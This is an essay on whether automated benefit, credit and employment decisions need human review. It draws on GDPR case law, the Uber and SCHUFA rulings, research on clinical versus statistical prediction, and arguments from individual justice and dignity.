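An explanation can tell the claimant why a decision left her unable to pay her rent without giving her a way to challenge it. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban therefore treat contestation as a right of its own. The GDPR provides this right but barely specifies how it should work, so they looked at existing dispute systems, including those for credit card charges and for copyright complaints about online material. Such systems depend heavily on details such as who must receive notice, how long each side has to reply and what standard the decision-maker applies. If the law leaves these details open, the organisation that made the decision will usually design the procedure for challenging it.

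A right to contest protects people from errors and lets them take part in a process they would otherwise have no say in. Abiri asks for accessible challenges, impartial review and remedies that fix both the result and the rule behind it. Even if the benefit office restored the claimant's March payment within a day, her next late payday would cause the same problem unless the office also changed the tool.

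### Whether any of this needs a human

Much of a hearing doesn't obviously need a human official. The office could add a button to its letter for claimants whose employers paid two months' wages at once, check the uploaded payslip automatically and restore the payment within minutes. For this claimant, that would be better than waiting three weeks for an official.

Like the monitored rule, the button works only for explanations that somebody anticipated, and the colleague's wages probably wouldn't be on the list. But current language models can read a letter and compare it with the records, so a system could consider that explanation too. It would need the authority to accept an excuse that no rule covers, which an office could give it. A fair appeal also needs some independence from the original decision. A model that shares the first tool's data and assumptions will tend to repeat its mistakes,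 but a quite different system might be independent enough. So the second step of the argument looks false as a claim about what machines can do, and its defenders need to explain why a person should hear the appeal anyway.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq looked for such a reason in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and didn't find a general one. He considered four possible grounds:

- Human decisions might be more accurate across the population.
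- People have an interest in taking part and in receiving reasons.
- Machine decisions might be badly reasoned, or too little fitted to the individual.
- Machine decisions might harm people other than those they are about.

Each of these arguments is less persuasive when automated systems are compared with real officials. Officials also generalise from past cases, and many of them decide without hearing anybody or writing down a reason. Huq thinks the limits on machine decisions should come from what predictive tools can technically do. Within those limits, he proposes a right, enforceable in court, to "a well-calibrated machine decision", meant to address concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination.

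In statistics, a tool is calibrated if its scores match how often the predicted thing turns out to be true:

$$P(\text{fraud} \mid \text{score} = s) = s$$

If a tool is calibrated, nine in ten claims with a score of 0.9 should be fraudulent. Huq's right is broader than this, but the narrow meaning of calibration shows one difficulty with the right. If 1,000 claims score 0.9 and 900 of them are fraudulent, the tool is perfectly calibrated at that score, even if all 100 innocent claimants were flagged because of irregular paydays. An auditor who examined irregular paydays separately could discover this, but no claimant could tell from her own letter.

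That is both a strength and a weakness of Huq's proposal. An auditor who gets the tool corrected helps everyone it would have flagged, including people who would never have complained, which individual hearings rarely do. But even a well-calibrated tool gets some cases wrong, and a claimant whose payment has just stopped wants someone to look at her payslips. She could accept everything Huq says about the tool's design and still ask for a hearing.

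Calibration also depends on hearings, because the office can't tell whether a tool's flags are right without knowing which flagged claimants committed fraud. If it treats every unchallenged suspension as confirmed fraud, it will count innocent people who gave up as correct flags, and the tool will look better than it is. Random investigations could solve this, but they would need people to carry them out, though only for a sample of cases.

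Abiri replies instead that accuracy doesn't make power legitimate. Legitimacy here means that the people subject to a decision accept the authority behind it as rightful. Abiri draws on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, which found that people are more willing to accept even unfavourable decisions when authorities explain them intelligibly. If claimants see a machine's decisions as arbitrary, an office can't fix that by lowering its error rate. This is a good reason to provide hearings and explanations, but a weaker reason to involve a human, because an official who only appears to review files might also lead claimants to accept the authority as rightful.

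### Invented reasons

People are unreliable at reporting their own reasoning, which is a problem for anyone who wants a person to give reasons for a decision. In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs and asked participants to explain why they had chosen the face they had actually rejected. Participants missed most of the swaps and gave reasons anyway, occasionally praising a feature that only the rejected face had.

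Choosing between faces matters much less than stopping someone's income, and an official who has to defend a decision may pay closer attention. But inventing a reason is very easy at the benefit office. If the approval screen has a box for reasons, an official who clicked because the tool is usually right will type "undeclared income", and the claimant will receive a human reason that had nothing to do with why her payment stopped. She may then spend her appeal rebutting that reason, when it would have helped her more to be told that the tool flagged two deposits.

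Defenders of human reasons can reply that a stated reason commits the person who gives it, even if it doesn't accurately describe their thinking. Judges' written opinions probably aren't always accurate in that way either. Once the official has written "undeclared income", the claimant can show that she declared all of it, and he must then restore the payment or publicly give a better reason.

I think this is the best available answer, but it doesn't depend on a human having written the reason. The office could bind itself to the tool's stated grounds in the same way, and promise to restore any payment if those grounds turn out to be wrong. Either commitment matters only if somebody can enforce it.

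### Where the law draws the line

European courts and regulators have had to decide how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. In December 2023 the Court of Justice considered a case in which a bank had refused a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave only general information and said that its customers, such as the bank, made the decisions.

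The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither organisation would have had to answer to the applicant for the decision. The bank could say that a person had refused the loan but couldn't explain the score, while SCHUFA could explain the score but denied deciding anything. Rijo notes that the ruling brought credit bureaus within Article 22 alongside lenders.

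The same reasoning seems to apply to the benefit office, where the official relies almost entirely on the flag, though SCHUFA involved two separate organisations and a court might treat a single office differently. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017 support the same conclusion, since they require more than "a token review". Neither test is easy for an outsider to apply, because the log doesn't show whether an official read the files.

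The largest penalty so far for automated decisions didn't require anyone to make this distinction. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and the Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. The authority found that Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low. It also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about this.

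The triggers for suspected fraud show why drivers might have wanted a hearing. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that these triggers included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. A detour around a closed road can look unnecessary, and it is hard to tell from location data whether a driver meant to complete a trip. Drivers could easily have explained either, but they lost their income before anyone asked them.

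Uber has appealed and disputes some of the facts. It told Sterling that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that the fine was disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out the fraud suspensions and any deactivations in other years. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that Uber said it *no longer* deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did, although the newspaper may have paraphrased loosely. According to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), Uber also says that the fraud suspensions at issue ended in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations ended in 2022.

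If the fine is upheld, it will show that ignoring Article 22 can be very expensive, since it came to almost 2% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. It won't show how much review would have been enough, because the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", in the words of *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint. A commentary in the National Law Review draws the practical lesson that a reviewer needs enough information, the power to decide and the ability to depart from the system's recommendation. That advice is sensible but goes further than the decision.

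An earlier case involving Uber is more relevant. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's dismissal of several drivers for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had been involved, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both houses of Parliament, said in a September 2026 report that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop isn't enough (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their view in the time available.

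The benefit official's review meets none of these conditions. He has no payslips, his supervisor counts how many cases he completes, and he sees the word "fraud" before anything else. Better records and more time would solve the first two problems. Independence is harder to achieve, since even a careful reader who starts from a flag may look for evidence that supports it. The office could show him the file first and reveal the flag only after he had written down his own view, which would make the review much more genuine but also much slower.

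The committee's other concern was that people can't challenge what they don't know about. In human rights law, this falls under the right to an effective remedy. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, cite the report's example of an employer whose AI monitoring leads to unfounded disciplinary action. An employee who doesn't know about the monitoring will have trouble finding the error. The committee recommended a new AI law and stronger safeguards for automated decisions. But the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, said in evidence that the challenges to privacy and data protection weren't "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

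The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments. Ministers already have the power to define meaningful involvement, and they could use it to lower the standard as well as raise it. While the legislation was still before Parliament, Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* warned that the bill might let the government waive restrictions where a human couldn't feasibly influence a system.

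### Review before a decision and appeal after it

An office that accepts all of this still has to decide when a person should review a case. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court allowed officials to stop disability benefits before holding a hearing. It told courts to weigh how much the person stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and how much it would burden the government. The Court thought a full hearing could wait because disability benefits didn't depend on financial need and the evidence was mostly medical reports. The welfare recipients in *Goldberg*, by contrast, might have had nothing to live on while they waited for a hearing.

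Commentators often turn this into an inequality. A safeguard is worth adding if

$$\Delta p \cdot H > C$$

where $\Delta p$ is the reduction in the chance of a wrongful decision, $H$ is the harm such a decision does, and $C$ is the cost of the safeguard per case.

Suppose the tool flags 1,000 claims a month, 100 of them from innocent people. An official who spends half an hour on each file clears 60 of the innocent claimants. The office could instead suspend all 1,000 payments and wait for appeals, each of which takes three hours. Half of the innocent claimants appeal and win, and 50 guilty ones appeal and lose. The office could also send a letter two weeks before it stops any money, and have an official review only the cases of people who object. If the people who would have appealed also object to the letter, the figures, all invented, are as follows.

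| Arrangement | Staff time | Innocent people who lose their payment | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official reviews every flag first | 500 hours | 40 | All suspensions wait for the official |
| Appeal after suspension | 300 hours | 100, of whom 50 get it back | Innocent claimants wait for their money |
| Warning letter, then review of objections | 300 hours | 50 | Payments to fraudsters continue for at least two weeks |

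Reviewing every flag takes an official half an hour a case and reduces the chance of a wrongful suspension by 6 percentage points. Ignoring any guilty claimants whom the official lets off, if that half-hour costs £15, review is worth doing under the *Mathews* test when a wrongful suspension does more than £250 of harm, as a month without rent money surely does. But the warning letter prevents almost as many wrongful suspensions for 200 fewer hours of work, and it would prevent more than review does if 80 of the 100 innocent claimants objected instead of 50.

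That response rate matters a great deal because both the letter and the appeal leave the work to the claimant. She has to open the letter, understand it, find her payslips and reply in time. People who are ill, read the language badly or work long hours are less likely to manage this, and many of them have little money to fall back on. When an official reviews every file, someone who never replies gets the same attention as someone with a lawyer. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected soon after *Mathews* that the test also leaves out the dignity of the person affected, which can't be measured as a reduction in errors.

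British law now relies more on reviewing decisions after they are made. In *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), the law firm Mills & Reeve advises companies to keep a human available to step in when someone feels an automated result is unfair. That is probably enough for a refused discount or a delayed refund, but when a decision affects someone's income, it leaves out everyone who doesn't complain, including people who never learned that a machine had made the decision.

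## Judgement and attention to the particular case

Paying an official to read every file makes sense only if the official can notice something that the tool misses. Many defenders of human control argue that rules and statistical models sort people by shared features and so miss whatever is special about one person's situation, but that someone with experience and good judgement will notice it.

### Where general rules run out

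Aristotle made this argument about law in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Lawmakers have to write in general terms, but human affairs are too varied for a general rule to fit every case. Aristotle thought that when a law gives the wrong result in a case the lawmaker did not foresee, a judge should decide it as the lawmaker would have. He called this correction equity and compared it to the soft lead rulers that builders on Lesbos bent around irregular stones.

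The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a different problem in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A sign banning vehicles from a park clearly keeps out cars, but it is less clear whether it keeps out a child's electric toy car. Hart said that rules have an "open texture", meaning that they are settled in core cases and unsettled at the edges. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they would want in the ones they missed, so whoever applies the rule has to choose.

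A claimant who receives a colleague's wages by mistake could run into either problem. If the regulations don't define "income", nobody has decided whether the word covers money that she must give back, and closer study of her bank account won't settle it. If the regulations count every deposit, their meaning is clear, but she would lose her rent money because of somebody else's error. The tool's data also don't show the payroll mistake. Better data could fix that, but somebody would still have to decide what an unclear rule should mean or when to depart from a clear one.

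### Individual justice

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) calls the ideal behind these arguments "individual justice". It requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this ideal.

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) explains why a model can't judge each case individually. A model uses only a person's recorded features, so anyone else with the same features gets the same result. Machine-learning researchers use the term "individual fairness" for a measure that requires similar people to receive similar results. But as Binns points out, even a model that meets this requirement bases each person's result on what happened to others like her, and describing people in finer detail only makes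 the groups of similar people smaller.

Individual justice differs from accuracy. Suppose the tool clears the part-time worker because 97% of people with her pattern of deposits turned out to be honest. The result is right, but the tool inferred it from other people's honesty without examining her own circumstances. If an official instead studied her payslips carefully but misread one and wrongly suspended her payment, she would have received individual attention and a worse result. Individual justice is therefore a non-instrumental ground for human control, and a low error rate doesn't satisfy it.

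But no human can judge a case entirely on its own either. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts two opposing views on this. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that this delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so, because the causes of his behaviour are personal to him. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered critics of this kind in 1952. If every patient were unique, he said, doctors would have no basis for treatment, since they too rely on what they saw happen to other patients. Similarly, the benefit official recognises two wages in March as a missed payday because he has seen missed paydays before.

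A weaker version of the ideal is easier to defend. It requires the decision-maker to be open to any fact or reason that bears on the case, including ones nobody listed beforehand. An official can do that while drawing on experience. But this version no longer provides a quick proof that the decision-maker must be human, because whether a machine can be open in this way depends on the machine.

Both versions conflict with another principle that people trace to Aristotle, that like cases should be treated alike. Suppose two claimants are each mistakenly paid a colleague's wages. One official decides that the money isn't income and leaves the first claimant's payment alone, while another suspends the second's. Both officials considered the file on its merits, but the second claimant has a fair complaint. Binns notes that the principle of consistency has little content until somebody specifies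 which similarities count. An office can therefore reduce the conflict by requiring officials to give a reason for every exception and to apply that reason to anyone else it fits. The drawback, for a defender of human judgement, is that recorded exceptions turn into rules, and after a few years the office would have guidance on mistaken wages that software could follow.

Someone still has to decide which cases are relevantly alike, for example, whether a cleaner with four employers and irregular pay is like a salaried worker with unexplained deposits. The philosophers Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that where society is already structurally unjust, algorithms on their own don't model these similarities finely enough, and that correcting them takes a capacity to deliberate that only humans have. This is a good argument for having people deliberate about the tool's categories, but a weaker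 one for having a person look at every file, since people could settle many such questions once, for everyone.

Binns also warns that offices may apply human judgement unevenly. If only claimants who write persuasive letters reach an official, the rest miss out on individual justice because the model decides their claims.

### What professional judgement adds

Discretion is only the freedom to decide that rules leave to an official. An official who tosses a coin over every doubtful file exercises discretion without showing judgement. Defenders of professional judgement have in mind someone who can use that freedom well and has a duty to do so.

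Part of judgement is tacit knowledge, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up by saying that we can know more than we can tell. An experienced social worker who sees a tidy flat and a silent child may sense that something is wrong before she can say why. Professionals acquire this knowledge by handling real cases while someone more experienced corrects them.

The duty comes from the profession. Doctors, lawyers and social workers follow codes of conduct that their employers didn't write, and a professional body can bar them from practice if they break those codes. They also have duties to the person they serve, which may conflict with what their employer wants. A social worker whose manager tells her to close a case can refuse and point to her code, whereas an organisation that dislikes a model's decisions can change the model's settings.

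Legal systems depend on people who can exercise judgement in particular cases. *Proceduralizing control and discretion* argues that a legal decision-maker's discretion provides proportionality and common sense, prevents gross miscarriages of justice, and gives people the encounter they need to feel heard. Solove and Matsumi (2024) defend human decision-makers against what they call the "Awful Human Argument", that people often decide badly and machines can do better. They argue that handing a decision about a person to an algorithm changes the nature of the decision, and they also doubt that combining humans with machines reliably improves it.

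This argument supports control by only some people. The benefit official belongs to no profession with its own code and may have had only two weeks of training. Tacit knowledge is also hard to verify. A prejudiced official who can't explain why a claimant seems dishonest sounds much like an expert who can't explain it, and the only way to tell them apart is to check how often each is right.

### Clinical against statistical prediction

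Researchers have been testing this for about a century. Recht describes how, in the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied men who came before the Illinois Parole Board. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as a man's age, his offence and whether he had ever held a job, scored each as 0 or 1, and added them up. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

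Burgess then compared his sum with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists, who were allowed to answer "uncertain".

| Who predicted | Right when predicting success on parole | Right when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's sum, with no "uncertain" answers | 86% | 51% |

The American psychologist Paul Meehl collected about twenty such comparisons in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He used "clinical prediction" for a specialist combining the information in their head, and "statistical prediction" for a formula combining it using past frequencies. The formulas were seldom worse than the specialists and often much better. Meehl thought formulas could improve care and take over part of the clinician's work, but he was not hostile to clinicians.

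The largest later test is *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis in which William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts on average. They were clearly better in 63 studies and about as good in 65. The experts were clearly better in only eight, and in most of those they had information that the formula lacked. Experience made little difference. The experts did relatively worse when the data included an interview, which counts against the view that meeting the claimant is the way to understand her. In another meta-analysis, led by Aegisdottir (2006), 52% of the 48 comparisons favoured statistics, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the clinician, according to Recht.

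Recht thinks the result is nearly inevitable given how researchers score the contest. Suppose 100 claims look identical in the data and 90 of them are fraudulent. A rule that suspends all 100 is right 90 times. An official who has only the same data and clears ten of them can't know which ten to pick, so on average he will clear nine fraudsters and one innocent claimant, and be right 82 times. In general, if a share *q* of identical cases are fraudulent and the decision-maker suspends a share *r* of them, the expected share of correct decisions is

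$$r q + (1-r)(1-q)$$

When *q* is above one half, the average score is highest if *r* equals 1. So if the future resembles the past, nobody can beat the rule that always gives the more common answer. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because choosing to score by an average determines which procedure scores best.

Officials do worse than this comparison suggests, because they disagree with one another and their own judgements vary. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales et al., 2007), a study of American asylum decisions, found that in one Miami court a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built a statistical model of how each of 29 clinicians usually weighed test scores. Most of the models diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinicians they imitated, because a model always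 gives the same score the same weight.

Discretion also allows bias. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, and reported in 2004 that CVs with typically white names got about 50% more callbacks than identical ones with typically black names. Models trained on biased decisions copy the bias. But an auditor can check a model for bias by changing only the name on a file and running it again, which they can't do with an official.

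This evidence is strong, but it covers less than people sometimes claim. First, which method counts as "more accurate" depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes differences between doctors and diagnostic rules largely to the threshold each uses for a positive result, and concludes that the better method depends on the benefits of true positives and the harms of false ones. An official who looks less accurate than the tool may be more reluctant to stop an innocent person's income. Second, Meehl limited his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers, and thought that open-ended questions needed a clinician. The studies can show that a formula is better at predicting who will turn out to have hidden a job, but not whether a mistaken payment *ought* to count as income, because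 no later event can prove that judgement right.

### The broken leg

Meehl gave the best-known example of a fact that makes a formula's prediction wrong. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so the formula predicts that he will go this Friday. But he has just broken his leg, and anyone who knows this will correctly predict that he will stay at home.

Meehl accepted that people can notice such things, but replied that we should still count how often their exceptions turn out to be correct. Glotz stays at home on one Friday in ten, so the odds against it are nine to one. Suppose a friend thinks he looks tired, and that Glotz looks tired three times as often on Fridays when he stays at home as on Fridays when he goes to the cinema. That reduces the odds to three to one against his staying at home, so the friend should still predict that he will go. A sign would justify overruling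 the formula here only if it were more than nine times as common when the formula is wrong as when it is right.

The same holds for the benefit official, whose review reduces errors only if he corrects more than he introduces. If 10 in 100 flags are wrong, he has to be more than 9 times as likely to clear an innocent claimant as a guilty one, and if 4 in 100 are wrong, more than 24 times. A payslip can easily give him evidence that strong, but a claimant's nervous voice on the phone almost certainly can't.

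A broken leg is an unusually good exception because it is easy to verify, its effect on a trip to the cinema is obvious, and the formula doesn't account for it. Most things that make a case feel special lack at least one of these features, because their effect is weak or unmeasured, or the data already reflect them. People also remember the exceptions that worked, and an official rarely learns what happened to the claimants he cleared. So people tend to see far more valid exceptions than there are, which is one reason experts in experiments often do worse when they can overrule a formula.

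Exceptions may still be fairly common as a whole, even if each kind is rare. Late wages, a colleague's pay, a refunded deposit and a loan from a sister might each affect one claimant in a thousand, but there are a great many such exceptions. Researchers also usually give the expert and the formula the same information, whereas the claimant knows far more about her own circumstances than is in the two sets of records the benefit tool uses. In the meta-analysis, most of the few cases where experts did better than the formula were ones where they had extra information. This supports collecting more facts about the particular case, above all by asking the claimant, much more than it supports trusting an official's feeling about the facts already in the file.

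### When software can read the letter

A fraud tool that uses only deposit and wage data handles context badly, and much of this argument for human control has depended on that weakness. In 1986 Meehl remarked that computers could barely recognise printed characters. Recht observes that language models can now process detailed health records, and that the range of material machines can read keeps growing.

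Studies that compare language models with professionals don't suggest that open-ended work is beyond machines. In September 2025 the AI company OpenAI published GDPval, a test in which experienced professionals from 44 occupations, including social workers and lawyers, set tasks from their own jobs. Other professionals then compared the models' work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. They rated the best model's work at least as good as the expert's in just under half of the comparisons. In December OpenAI reported about 71% for a newer model. The company has an obvious interest in such results. The test also didn't require the model to find out what information was missing, because whoever set the task supplied the relevant documents.

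In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a mock appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Different versions of the appeal varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The human judges responded to sympathy and hardly at all to precedent. The model did the reverse, and Posner and Saran couldn't change this by instructing it differently. Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), found that a newer model also gave the legally correct answer more consistently than federal judges did.

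If the judges' sympathy led them to correct a harsh rule, they were practising equity, and the result favours them. But the defendant's appeal didn't legally depend on how likeable he was, so a critic could fairly call their sympathy favouritism. The experiment shows that experienced judges attend to the individual defendant, but not that they attend to the right things. Evidence of this kind is still scarce. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), who review research on algorithms and human judges, call for more direct comparisons between the two, partly because such comparisons could teach us about the judges.

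If machines became good at context, the instrumental version of this argument would weaken, as it would for any skill that machines acquire. One instrumental reason might last longer. An official's blind spot affects the cases he handles, and a colleague or an appeal may correct it. If every office uses the same model, its blind spot affects everyone in the same way. But the variety among officials that protects claimants from a shared mistake also produced the asylum lottery in Miami, so anyone who defends human judgement for its variety must also account for that lottery.

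The strength of the non-instrumental version depends on what individual justice means. If it means openness to whatever bears on the case, a system that reads the claimant's letter, asks her a sensible question and takes the answer into account may well provide it. Hill's reply about doctors applies again to the objection that the system is still generalising from its training data. If individual justice means that *a person* must consider her, no improvement in machines can weaken the claim. But the claim is then about what people owe one another, rather than about noticing what is special in a case, and it needs the support of an argument about dignity.

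### When a reliable system is outside its range

Another argument holds that a person still has a role even if the machine is usually better. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks when a human expert should believe a system with a better record than their own. One answer, which Lange calls AI Preemptionism, is that the expert should set aside their own reasons and adopt the system's output, because mixing in a less reliable opinion only lowers accuracy. Lange objects that users will assume the system has considered everything, that it gives no sign of uncertainty when it is wrong, and that a doctor who adopts an unexplained diagnosis gives up her own reasons without getting new ones.

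Lange proposes that people defer by default, but withhold or revisit their deference in four situations. The benefit tool could meet all of them:

- The question lies outside the area in which somebody has validated the system, for example because the office tested the tool on salaried staff and now uses it on casual workers.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors, such as forty flags from one employer.
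- A comparably reliable source disagrees, perhaps the tax authority's own record of her wages.
- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider, such as a payslip.

Lange concludes that these situations need a human arbiter for reasons of knowledge, apart from any moral or political value. Meehl's evidence does not refute this argument, which requires people to outperform the system only in special circumstances. Lange also thinks that few current systems are reliable enough to deserve deference, though some narrow medical imaging tools come close.

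The arbiter's job is harder than it sounds because the last situation is a broken-leg case, and an official who looks for reasons to doubt the tool is likely to find too many. It also isn't clear that all four situations need a human. Software can flag a new claim that looks unlike the cases used in testing, and a second system can signal disagreement. Another program could then decide what to do about the warning, unless there is a further reason for wanting a person.

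Lange hopes that the arrangement will also keep experts in practice, because they must stay alert for exceptions. This seems optimistic, since a person who defers in 99 cases out of 100 gets little practice at deciding cases. Recht lists decision fatigue and the erosion of expertise among the natural shortcomings of such tools. An office that wanted a capable arbiter would probably have to give its officials some cases to decide from scratch as training, and accept the extra mistakes they would make.

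Lange's list also suggests where to put the arbiter. Someone who monitors all the flags together can tell that the tool was tested on the wrong kind of worker or that it keeps flagging the same employer, which an official reading one file can't. But the claimant's payslip is in her kitchen drawer, and it will reach the office only if somebody asks her for it.

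## Dignity and the authority to decide about others

Suppose the benefit office built a system that asked the claimant for her payslip, read it and restored her money the same day, and that made fewer serious mistakes than any official. Someone who still wanted a person to decide could no longer appeal to accuracy. They would have to argue that a machine wrongs the claimant by judging her at all, or that a machine can't have the right to decide what happens to her.

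### Being treated as a data point

Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means. In the 1950s the German lawyer Günter Dürig turned this into a legal test, under which the state violates someone's dignity if it degrades them to an object or a replaceable quantity. Germany's Constitutional Court applied the idea to data in 1969. It said the state may not register and catalogue a citizen's whole personality, even for anonymous statistics, but it upheld the survey at issue, which asked households about their holidays.

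Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Data as a Human Right*, make a broader charge against the digital economy. They use the word "DatAIsm" for a way of organising society that reduces persons to datapoints in order to predict and control them, and they argue that nobody can reduce dignity to calculation. As an argument about decisions, the charge might run as follows:

1. An authority that decides about someone owes her respect, which includes recognising her as a person with a life and reasons of her own.
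2. Recognition is an attitude, so only a being with attitudes can give it.
3. The software that makes decisions has no attitudes.
4. So when software decides alone, nobody gives her the recognition she is owed, even if the decision is right.

The first step can't apply to every decision. A pension office that pays everyone from the age of 67 considers only their age, and hardly anyone finds this degrading. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson's account of treating people as individuals helps to explain why. On his view, we must give reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has chosen to live, and we must not judge her choices in a way that disparages her ability to choose for herself. The pension office doesn't judge anyone's choices. But labelling a claim "probable fraud" attributes a dishonest choice to the claimant because other people with similar deposits made one. The respect argument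 is therefore much stronger against automated accusations than against automated checks of facts such as age.

One could also doubt that the recognition has to come at the moment of decision. City planners show respect for wheelchair users by putting in ramps, even though no planner is there when someone uses one. The staff of a benefit office could show respect in the same way, by designing a system that always asks people for an explanation before accusing them. This seems right for most of an office's work but is less convincing for the accusation itself. A ramp serves everyone alike, whereas an accusation singles out one person, who may reasonably think that somebody should be prepared to make it to her.

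### What people mean by a human touch

Philosophers can't work out by reasoning alone what people find cold about automated decisions. For *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020) asked 60 people in late 2019, in five three-hour workshops of 12. Two workshops were in Germany and one each in Finland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Nearly all of the researchers worked for Google or for Ipsos, a market research firm, and participants learned who was funding the study only if they asked.

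After an hour's introduction to AI, groups of six each discussed two of four invented scenarios: diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring people's credit, and recognising faces for the police. Much of the design came from the citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry. Participants chose between systems that were 75%, 85% and 95% accurate, and the most accurate one always offered the least transparency. Transparency meant an explanation in every scenario except facial recognition, where it meant regular outside oversight and the chance to have a human review the match.

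Participants often asked for a "human touch", and they meant several things by it. Some trusted human knowledge more. Some wanted a person to judge things that are hard to specify, such as whether an applicant would suit a team or how much a worn hip makes a patient suffer. A Finnish participant wanted a person to explain a bad result with empathy, rather than a machine that just tells people they are bad. Others felt that leaving humans out of a decision devalued the person it was about, which is the view closest to the philosophers' argument about respect.

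Participants also wanted room to negotiate, which Woodruff and colleagues call "negotiability" and distinguish from contesting a decision. A person who negotiates accepts that the decision was correct under the rules and asks the office to go beyond them, rather than arguing that it got the facts wrong or misapplied its rules. One British participant imagined asking an employer to hire her for a month and see how fast she learned. An American described a family whose other debts all become harder to pay when a child falls out of a tree and the medical bills arrive.

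Participants even valued inconsistency, because it gave them more chances. Two Americans agreed that calling a credit card company at eleven and again at one could produce different answers. A German participant feared that if every employer used the same system, someone could send a thousand applications and get the same rejection each time. An American chose the least accurate facial recognition system, reasoning that the police wouldn't trust it enough to use its matches as evidence. But several people saw no need for a human when a camera had clearly caught a driver running a red light or parking in a prohibited zone.

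The study shows which reasons people give but not how common those reasons are. The researchers didn't publish the votes because the voting procedure varied between workshops. Participants heard no expert witnesses, and they discussed hypothetical situations that most of them didn't see as common in their daily lives. The researchers had also partly exaggerated the differences between the options participants chose from.

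Negotiability is also hard to defend on grounds of dignity, because it leaves room for favouritism. One American participant remembered, or imagined, a bank manager in the Old West who lent to a customer because he trusted him and knew his family. Customers whose families the manager didn't know, or disliked, presumably fared worse. Woodruff and colleagues acknowledge that institutions adopted rules and automation largely to get rid of such favouritism. They also point out that participants disliked the rigidity of the systems of the time, and that designers might build more flexible ones. A credit card company could, for instance, authorise a language model to grant three months' grace to a family with sudden medical bills. Even if a machine can negotiate, people would still miss knowing that another person thought them worth the trouble.

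### Contempt, shame and indifference

Many human decisions show no respect for the people they affect. In the 1960s, caseworkers in several American states searched the homes of mothers on welfare at night, looking for signs of a man whose presence would end the payments. An automated check of the women's bank records would have been more respectful than these searches.

Defenders of the respect argument can reply that the caseworkers had a duty to show respect and failed in it, as people often do. That is a fair answer to anyone who denies that respect is owed, but it doesn't help an office choose between a machine and the officials it employs. If those officials are contemptuous, putting them in charge means claimants will be treated without respect, even though the officials are capable of showing it.

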